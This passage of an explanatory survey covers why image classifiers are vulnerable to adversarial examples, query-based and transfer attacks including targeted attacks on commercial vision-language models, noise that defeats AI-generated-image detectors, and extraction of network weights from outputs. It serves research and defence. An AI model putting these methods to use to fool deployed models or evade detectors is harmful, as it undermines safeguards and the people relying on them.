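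Experiments with Gaussian noise show that adversarial examples are rare, but it is doubtful that they lie in pockets. When Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of the space around randomly chosen pictures, they saw long, nearly flat boundaries between labels that bent sharply only where several labels met. They did not measure the curvature in all dimensions, which is difficult, but the accuracy of their √(d/m) rule also suggests that it is low. A picture near a flat boundary has a huge region of wrong answers on the other side. Random noise misses this region because almost all random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary.

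Flat boundaries fit better with the proposal in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The success of FGSM, which takes a single straight step, also supports this proposal. So do the attacks by Szegedy and colleagues on linear classifiers trained on MNIST. An average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks, reduced the accuracy of a classifier with no hidden layers to zero.

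Linearity alone can't explain how close the boundary is, though. Szegedy and colleagues trained two more exactly linear classifiers with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and fooling them took larger average distortions of 0.1 and 0.14. The test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that the network is often responding to real evidence that people don't use. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two labels, written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the correct label. It is robust if this is still true after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every picture. The shape of a cat's ears might be robust. A faint texture slightly more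 common in photographs of cats might be useful but not robust, because an attacker can add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy and nothing else, so the network learns both kinds. To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They took an ordinary classifier and its training pictures.
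2. For each picture, they chose a target label and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier give that label.
3. They replaced the picture's correct label with the target. A photograph that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The table shows its accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

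| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. Under a fixed rule, every training image of a dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animal would get every dog wrong in the test. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned what real cats have in common from perturbations that people can barely see.

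The result in the middle row is less clear-cut. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that visible features leak through slightly when the targets are random, and that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from them.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an attack-resistant network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

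This also fits with the failure of random noise. A random pattern has almost no overlap with any particular faint texture, for the √n reason given earlier, while an attacker can use the gradient to find which texture to add.

But predictive features do not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use such features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that predictive but fragile features are enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the remaining cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory of non-robust features does not cover them.

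### High-dimensional geometry

In other theories, the cause is the number of dimensions. At the 2014 reading group, David Choi pointed out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most images might be close to some decision boundary regardless of the classifier.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space a label takes up. They started with pictures of pure random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident of, say, "cat". After collecting many such pictures, they measured the variance λ along each independent direction and computed the participation ratio:

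dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The result is 3,072 if the pictures vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, and 1 if they vary in only one. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the images the network labels "cat" fill almost the whole space, so every picture of a dog is very close to one of them.

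They then examined 18 networks with different robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, although nobody had trained them for that. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the pictures that had started as noise became recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

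The correlation is striking, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, since training against attacks could change both. The two measurements also aren't independent. The search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the final pictures keep nearly all of that variation, so the measured dimension is bound to be high. A high measured dimension therefore partly reflects how close the boundary is.

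A simplified model in the same paper, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, correctly predicts that the region gets closer as its dimension rises, but still places it too far away for an attacker to reach. As the dimension rises to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid's surface falls from about 500 to about 50, which is a distance of about 7. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 norm of at most 1.74.

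Geometry also doesn't explain the relabelling experiment. If the "cat" region were very large, every dog image would be near an image the network classifies as "cat", but that wouldn't explain why a new network could learn about real cats from the perturbations.

### Features that share the same units

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. With only two dimensions, for example, at most two features can have directions at right angles to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

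aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where aⱼ is the true strength of the feature and vⱼ is its direction. The second term is interference. It stays small on ordinary pictures, which contain few features at once, but an attacker can raise many features together. If 100 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "ostrich". With random signs, the typical change is 0.05. This is the √n argument again, applied inside the network.

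Stevinson and colleagues first tested the idea on a small artificial task. The inputs come in groups, one for each class, and the correct label is the group with the largest total, so they could check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer as well as the network's. When a linear network had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, PGD found almost exactly the perturbations predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each budget tested produced no adversarial examples. Both networks are linear, so this is further evidence that linearity alone is not enough to produce them.

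The results on images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlaps between class directions in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the new one. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, where attacks still succeeded. The narrow network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the wide one. In normal networks, overlap between the final class directions therefore explains little, though overlap in earlier layers may still matter. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

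*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the paper's toy networks, which represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and training on attacked inputs reduced the superposition.

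In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They compared versions with different amounts of this training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The autoencoder rebuilt the outputs of the robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since those outputs could be easier to rebuild for other reasons, such as being simpler. They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory would predict. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

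Superposition and predictive features are compatible, since a faint texture may be real evidence for "cat" and the network may also store it in a direction that overlaps with "dog". Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how each network represents the pattern, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another. The relabelling experiment is the stronger evidence at present because it used ordinary image classifiers and changed the training data directly, whereas the best evidence for superposition comes from toy networks.

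### Do the perturbations affect people too?

If some perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong label, people might respond to it slightly too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that they do. In its example of a machine's error, a network confidently labels a photograph of an elephant "clock" after a subtle change that a person might dismiss as a harmless flaw in the image. The influence on human perception is much weaker, and can be just a slight bias towards one answer while the person still sees an elephant.

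*Humans can decipher adversarial images* tests whether people can work out which wrong label a machine has given. An experiment with altered handwritten digits suggested that they can, but the paper gives reasons for caution: the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, often covered important parts of the digit, and had only ten possible labels. A further experiment therefore used LaVAN, an attack that can make a network label a daisy "jaguar" by changing only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the photograph. A correct guess would not mean that the attack had fooled the person, who could see a daisy and still work out that the machine would answer "jaguar".

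## What can an attacker do without the weights?

An attacker who can only send pictures to a model and read its answers can still measure the input gradient, but the measurement is slow. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass give the whole gradient. Without them, the attacker has to change the pixel values one at a time and see what happens to the loss. The usual method, a two-sided finite difference, raises a pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the results:

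gᵢ ≈ [loss with xᵢ + h − loss with xᵢ − h] / 2h

In the four-pixel classifier, with h = 0.01, the loss for "dog" is 0.52109 when the second pixel is brightened by h and 0.50504 when it is darkened by h. The estimated slope is 0.01605 / 0.02, or about 0.80, and backpropagation gave 0.803.

The four-pixel picture needs eight queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient needs 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would need about three million. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 536,406 queries per gradient for Inception v3, which takes larger pictures. At 20 milliseconds per query, each of those gradients would take about three hours.

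Query attacks are practical only because an attacker doesn't need the full gradient, or an accurate one. FGSM, for example, uses only the signs.

### Estimating part of the gradient

ZOO (zeroth order optimisation) is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for models that return scores. The original attack uses the logits, which a service does not normally return, so ZOO uses the logarithms of the softmax scores. In principle this loses nothing, because the difference between two log scores equals the difference between the two logits, but the service has to return the scores to enough decimal places.

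ZOO saves queries by changing the picture without first measuring the full gradient. At each step, it picks 128 pixel values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and changes those values. For large pictures, it also computes the noise at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise instead of 268,203.

The table compares ZOO with the white-box attack. It gives the success rate, with the average L2 norm of the perturbation in brackets.

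| Model and goal | Carlini–Wagner, with weights | ZOO, scores only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 100% (1.48) | 100% (1.50) |
| MNIST, chosen label | 100% (2.01) | 98.9% (1.99) |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.20) |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 100% (0.38) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| Inception v3, any wrong label | 100% (0.37) | 88.9% (1.20) |

On small pictures, having the weights saves an attacker time but hardly improves the result. On Inception v3, which takes larger pictures, ZOO works without the weights and its noise was about three times as large as that of an attack that used them. Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) rule, where d is the number of values in the picture and m the number of directions the attacker can use, predicts a factor of about nine for 3,072 random directions. The smooth, enlarged patterns that ZOO uses therefore seem to work better than random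 ones.

The Inception v3 attack ran for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes per picture. Making the model give a chosen label was harder. Chen and colleagues tried this on one picture, a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and aimed for "grand piano". They succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. That label's score was only just above 0.6%, but it was the highest. The result shows that such an attack is possible, but a test on one picture can't show how often it works.

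Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, which is smaller than one grey level (about 0.0039). A service that accepts only 8-bit image files would receive two identical pictures and return the same score for both, so the attacker would need a larger h.

Attacks based on natural evolution strategies, or NES, change all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a random pattern u, queries the model with a little of u added to the picture and again with it subtracted, and multiplies u by the difference in loss. Averaging the results over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient. With 50 patterns, which take 100 queries, and 150,528 pixel values, this estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about √(50/150,528), or 0.018. That is still about seven times the similarity of a single random pattern, which is typically about 0.0026, and the attack can take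 many such steps.

### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do not estimate a gradient at all. Under an L∞ budget, their attack works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, add or subtract ε at random for each colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to either ε or −ε.
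3. Query the model. Keep the change if it has reduced the lead of the correct label over the next best label, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

If the first square covers 5% of a 224 by 224 picture, it is 50 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 queries, its area halves after 10 queries, again after 50, again after 200, and so on. Early queries therefore test thousands of pixel values at once, and later ones make finer corrections.

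Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters combine values in a small patch of the picture, so changes with the same sign in one patch can add up. The attack also keeps the change to nearly every pixel value at the maximum allowed. On ImageNet classifiers, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of this kind when any wrong label counted as success.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack, which uses random search, sometimes beats even white-box attacks. This can happen when a network's gradients are misleading, as with the network that Zou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Random search doesn't use the gradient, so it can find adversarial examples that PGD, which follows the gradient, misses. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason.

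### Models with no slope to measure

Gradient estimation fails if small changes to the input leave the output exactly the same. Models built from decision trees behave this way. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a value is above 0.4, and every input with the same test results gets the same score. The measured slope is zero unless a change of h crosses one of the thresholds.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) shows that a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look almost immune. The paper tests attacks on XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, using tables of security data rather than images. One model distinguished phishing web addresses from legitimate ones with 98.1% accuracy. Averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, its accuracy was 98.0% under a simple version of ZOO but 36.2% under Square Attack.

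A lack of queries does not explain ZOO's failure. It used 980 queries per budget (20 for each of the 48 features, plus 20 more), while Square Attack used 150. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. On a second data set, of network intrusions, ZOO did some damage, but the averages were still far apart, at 88.6% and 29.9%. These are single runs on 300 test cases each, but the gap is so large that a defender who had tested only with ZOO would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

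### Fewer queries in 2026

For models with smoother outputs, estimating gradients now takes far fewer queries. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the scores it has received so far. This gives an expected slope in any direction and a measure of how uncertain that slope is. GRAPE makes five queries where they will reduce the uncertainty most, then takes up to 30 steps, querying the attacked model and updating its estimates after each one. It then repeats the cycle.

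At each step, GRAPE chooses the direction with the largest expected fall in the loss, assuming that the loss falls. Suppose two directions each have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, but the expected fall is 2.05 for the first and 0.21 for the second. GRAPE would choose the first, while an earlier method that uses only the probability would rate them equally.

GRAPE needed an average of 216 queries to get a wrong label on MNIST, compared with 719 for the best of eight other methods and 1,971 for plain random search. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 341, 1,123 and 3,222. Suwandi and Yin treat a CIFAR-10 picture as having 1,024 dimensions, so estimating a single gradient with two-sided differences would take 2,048 queries, six times GRAPE's average for a whole attack.

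However, the perturbation budgets were generous, with ε at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is 51 grey levels, more than six times the usual 8/255. The eight other methods did not include Square Attack, so it is unclear whether this method or Square Attack needs fewer queries.

### Attacks that see only the label

A model that returns only a label gives no sign of progress until the label changes, so label-only attacks start with a picture that the model already labels differently from the original. The attacker then moves this picture towards the original while keeping the labels different. To get a dog labelled "ostrich", they can start with a photograph of an ostrich.

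The Boundary Attack starts with a picture the model already mislabels and changes it by trial and error. It takes a small random step that stays at the same distance from the original, then a small step closer. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new picture. Otherwise it goes back and tries another step. The picture gradually moves along the boundary between the wrong label and the right one until it looks like the original.

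HopSkipJump chooses its steps more carefully:

1. Find the boundary between the current picture and the original by binary search. If the two are 100 apart in L2 norm, 14 queries locate the boundary to within 0.01.
2. From that point on the boundary, try many small random changes and record which ones give the wrong label.
3. Average the random changes, counting those that gave the wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The result points roughly away from the boundary, into the region with the wrong label.
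4. Move in that direction, then search for the boundary again.

Averaging random changes in this way resembles NES, but each query returns yes or no instead of a number, so the attacker needs more queries for an equally good estimate. Rajhans and Khawarev tested HopSkipJump on 120 cases instead of 300 because it uses so many queries.

These attacks start from an image the model already mislabels and use further queries to shrink the perturbation. A success rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with limits on both the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that searching for the smallest perturbation takes significantly more queries than finding one within a fixed size limit, even when the model returns scores.

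### Using noise from another network

An attacker can avoid most or all of these queries by computing the noise on a different network and hoping that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues tested how much transfer depends on training both networks on the same images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first network, on the second half. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits.

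They then computed noise that made the first network misread every altered digit, and tested the other two networks on the same digits. They also amplified the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the error rates.

| Network tested | Original noise (0.062) | Amplified noise (0.1) | Gaussian noise (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
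| Same layers, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% error rate is only 3.8 percentage points above the network's error rate without the noise. The amplified noise is more informative, because Gaussian noise of the same strength caused almost no errors, so the 43% error rate must come from the direction of the noise. The original noise was just large enough to cross the first network's boundary, and the other network's boundary usually lay a little further away in the same direction. This is also why a κ above zero helps Carlini–Wagner noise to transfer.

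In this test, sharing the training data mattered more than sharing the architecture. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that networks respond to faint patterns in the data. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so noise that contains them can mislead both.

The surrogate can even be much simpler than its target. Szegedy and colleagues computed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for a linear classifier and tried it on two networks with hidden layers. The networks misclassified 35.9% and 27.3% of the digits with this noise, and none with Gaussian noise of the same strength.

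### Training a surrogate

An attacker who has no similar network can train one. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed the best-known method. The attacker collects a small set of pictures, labels them with the hidden model, and trains a surrogate on the results. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to alter each picture in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest, labels the new pictures with the hidden model, and trains the surrogate again. The new pictures help the surrogate learn where the hidden model's decision boundaries are. The surrogate can imitate the hidden model this way even if their weights are not similar.

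Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own, starting with 150 pictures and adding more in five rounds. If each round doubles the set, that takes at most about 4,800 queries. The attacker can then attack any number of pictures without further queries. On MNIST, training the surrogate took about six minutes, and each FGSM attack took 0.002 seconds.

The surrogate attacks succeeded much less often than ZOO. With noise from a Carlini–Wagner attack on the surrogate, 33.3% of attempts on MNIST produced a wrong label and 26.7% produced the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 25.3% and 5.3%. FGSM with a very large ε of 0.4 produced a wrong label more often, in 40.6% of attempts on MNIST and 76.1% on CIFAR-10. The surrogates had the same architecture as their targets, which a real attacker could not count on.

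Chen and colleagues were promoting a different method, so they had little reason to tune the surrogate attacks. They also considered it impractical to train a surrogate for a model as large as Inception v3. This is less of an obstacle now that anyone can download large networks trained on millions of photographs. Some attacks use a surrogate to find likely directions for the noise, then query the real model to choose among them.

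### Why a chosen label transfers badly

An untargeted attack succeeds if the hidden model gives any wrong answer, even if the surrogate gives a different one. For example, the noise might make the surrogate label a dog as a wolf and the hidden model label it as a cat. A targeted attack needs both models to give the same wrong answer, such as "ostrich", so the region for that answer has to lie in the same direction from the image in both models.

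Tests on Claude 3.5, a commercial model that can describe pictures, show the gap. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its new attack made the model misdescribe 67% of the pictures, but only 26% of the descriptions matched the attacker's target. The rates for M-Attack, an earlier method, were 52% and 7%.

Attackers improve transfer mainly in two ways. An ensemble attack computes one perturbation against several surrogates by minimising the sum of their losses. A pattern that exploits an oddity of one network barely lowers the total, so the optimisation favours patterns that work on all of them. With input diversity, the program resizes the picture, shifts it or changes its brightness at random before computing the gradient at each step, so the noise can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

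*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the surrogates. Its commercial tests therefore used both an ensemble of surrogates and diverse inputs for every attack.

### Closed commercial models

Chen and colleagues cite an attack on a commercial service, the image-labelling company Clarifai, from as early as 2016. Today's targets are mostly vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in sentences. These models usually have an image encoder, a network that turns the image into lists of numbers, which then go to a language model. The encoders in commercial products are secret, but similar ones are freely available.

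The most extensive recent test is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Multimodal models of this kind have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a target picture rather than a target label. The attacker then tries to alter a photograph of one thing so that the encoder represents it like a photograph of another.

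The surrogates were five open models. Three were versions of CLIP, which learns to give a photograph and its caption similar numbers. The others were DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. At each of 300 steps, the program does the following:

1. It makes copies of the altered picture with different brightness and colour balance. The brightness factors run from a quarter to four.
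2. It runs the copies through the surrogates and compares the results with those for the target picture. One comparison covers the picture as a whole. Another sorts small patches into ten groups and matches them with similar groups in the target, giving less weight to groups that have no good match.
3. It averages the gradients and moves every pixel value by one grey level in the direction that makes the two pictures more alike, within a budget of 16/255. Surrogates on which the likeness is growing fastest get more weight.

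The researchers then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The researchers tested each commercial model on 1,000 pairs of pictures. The table gives the success rates alongside the best result among the earlier attacks they tested.

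| Model | New attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
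| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

These are high rates for targeted attacks on models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain them, because two of the older attacks, judged the same way, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. But the budget of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 that Paniagua and colleagues treat as the limit of invisibility, so some of the noise may be noticeable.

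Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by testing which values worked best on the six older commercial models, using 100 pairs. They did not use the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash to choose the settings, so the 66.7% average for those models is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from a new model. The average for the six older models was 75.0%, but it was 85.5% on the 100 pairs alone, so results from such small samples deserve caution.

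On the same small sample, the attack succeeded less often when individual techniques were removed. The success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour, to 69.2% without the comparison of patches, and to 80.0% when the five surrogates were weighted equally.

Such pictures can also work in the ordinary browser versions of these products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and an altered pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The attack partly worked on a picture of a bird, with descriptions drifting towards metal and scissors. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack fails.

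Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. All three GPT-5.6 models resisted attacks better than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found GPT-5 models more robust than GPT-4.1 models when asked whether a picture matched a caption, but that attack also altered the captions. In *SGHA-Attack*, M-Attack got Claude 3.5 to give the attacker's chosen description only 7% of the time. When Jia and colleagues tested M-Attack on Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded on 53.5% of the pictures. The later test used five surrogates instead of three and different scoring, so the increase may be due more to the attack and the test than to the model.

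## Can hidden weights be recovered?

Many attackers don't need to recover a model's weights, because they are already public. Anyone can download ResNet-50 or CLIP and compute its exact gradients on a home computer. If a company uses such a model unchanged in a product, the attacker has white-box access to the product's model too. Companies often train a public model a little further on their own pictures instead. The attacker then lacks the final weights but has the starting weights, which usually make a better surrogate than an unrelated network.

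### Detectors built from public parts

Some detectors of AI-generated images give the attacker white-box access even if nobody publishes the detector. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that reuse an image generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses and expands pictures. Generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux first produce a picture in compressed form, then expand it into pixels. The autoencoder usually reproduces pictures from its own generator more accurately than real photographs, so the detector runs a picture through it and measures how much the picture changes. A small change suggests that the picture is AI-generated.

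Such a detector has no separate classifier to hide. Someone who made a fake with Stable Diffusion already has the autoencoder and can use its gradients to find faint noise that makes the autoencoder reproduce the picture badly. Demchenko and colleagues did this in two ways, each with 20 steps of PGD. One moves the picture's compressed form as far as possible from the original, and the other directly increases the difference between the picture and its reproduction.

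They tested three detectors on 300 generated and 100 real pictures, altering only the generated ones. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With a noise budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the score generally fell to 0.5 or below. The noise also worked against detectors that used a different autoencoder from the attacker's, and it usually survived compression and blurring.

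One detector, RDD, has an optional second test that also uses the generator's denoising network. This test became more reliable as the noise got stronger, which weakened the first version of the attack considerably and the second version only a little.

Demchenko and colleagues warn that the attack may work less well on pictures from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders the attacker can't download. An outside defender can't download them either. The attack did work on the test pictures from Midjourney, a closed service, with the public autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2, which the detectors also used.

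### Copying a model and recovering its weights

If the weights are hidden, an attacker can try to copy the model's behaviour or recover its parameters. A behavioural copy, such as a surrogate, gives mostly the same answers as the original on ordinary pictures. In parameter recovery, the attacker tries to find the weights themselves, so that the copy matches the original on every input.

Attackers can only recover the weights up to changes that don't affect the network's output, but that is enough to compute the correct gradients. For example, the output stays the same if someone doubles all the weights leading into a unit, along with its bias (the constant it adds), and halves the weights leading out. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output either.

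In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) show that a rebuilt network can behave very differently from the original even when most of its weight directions have been recovered. A unit's weight direction is the set of ratios between the weights leading into it. For one CIFAR-10 network, they recovered 807 of 832 directions, but the rebuilt network gave the same label as the original for only 58.29% of pictures. This is probably partly because only about 54% of the recovered directions had the right sign, and a unit with the wrong sign turns on where it should be off.

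A second network, trained on artificial clusters of points, had the opposite result. Biswas and colleagues recovered only 139 of its 256 directions, but the rebuilt version agreed with it on every test point. That agreement is weak evidence of a successful extraction, because both networks classified every point correctly. The extraction program also had help that a real attacker would lack, including access to gradients and some of the true weights.

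### Why a ReLU network leaks its weights

Most research on parameter recovery concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the total if that is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it isn't (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed how to work out the unit's weights from that change.

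Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and one unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4. The next layer multiplies the unit's output by 3. At the point (0.5, 0.6), the total is exactly zero, so the unit is about to switch. If the rest of the network contributes slopes of 1 and 4 for the two pixels, the output has these slopes:

- unit off: (1, 4)
- unit on: (1 + 3 × 2, 4 − 3 × 1) = (7, 1)
- difference: (6, −3)

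The attacker can measure both sets of slopes by changing each pixel slightly on either side of the point. The difference between the two sets is proportional to (2, −1), the unit's weights. The attacker doesn't know the factor of 3, but the next layer can make up for any error in scale. The attacker can then work out the bias, because the unit's total must be zero at that point.

To find such a point, the attacker picks two inputs and measures the slope at each end of the line between them. If the slopes differ, at least one unit switches on the line, and a binary search can find where. After recovering every unit in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input. The attacker can then treat the rest of the network as a smaller network with known inputs and repeat the attack on its first layer.

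The change in slope does not reveal which side of the point is "on". A unit with weights (−2, 1) and bias 0.4 would switch at the same points and could cause the same change, so the attacker has to work out each unit's sign separately. In deeper layers, a unit receives nothing from earlier units that are off, so one switching point may reveal only some of its weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how attackers combine several points, with different earlier units on at each, to recover the rest.

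### Attacks that use the raw output

Carlini and colleagues took under an hour to extract an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 parameters. The time their method needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of units, so the method was practical only for small networks.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster method for recovering the signs. The paper reports that an attack on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs. The experiment therefore tested only one step of the extraction, and nobody had extracted the whole network from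 its outputs.

The step it skipped turned out to be the harder one. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found that networks trained on MNIST took much longer to extract than the "random" networks in earlier tests, and that deeper networks were harder to extract. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier methods generally failed beyond the third hidden layer, partly because they misidentified switches in deeper layers as belonging to the layer under attack.

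Liu and colleagues corrected this and extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. On the CIFAR-10 network, they recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but they had every weight they needed for only 73% of inputs. About 98% of this network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so missing a few weights in later layers barely lowers the percentage recovered. With 16 units per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

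All these attackers knew how many layers and units the network had. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need this information. The program guesses the size of a layer and attempts the extraction. If the layer has eight units and the guess is ten, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, which reveals the error. Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to protect a model.

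### Attacks that see only labels

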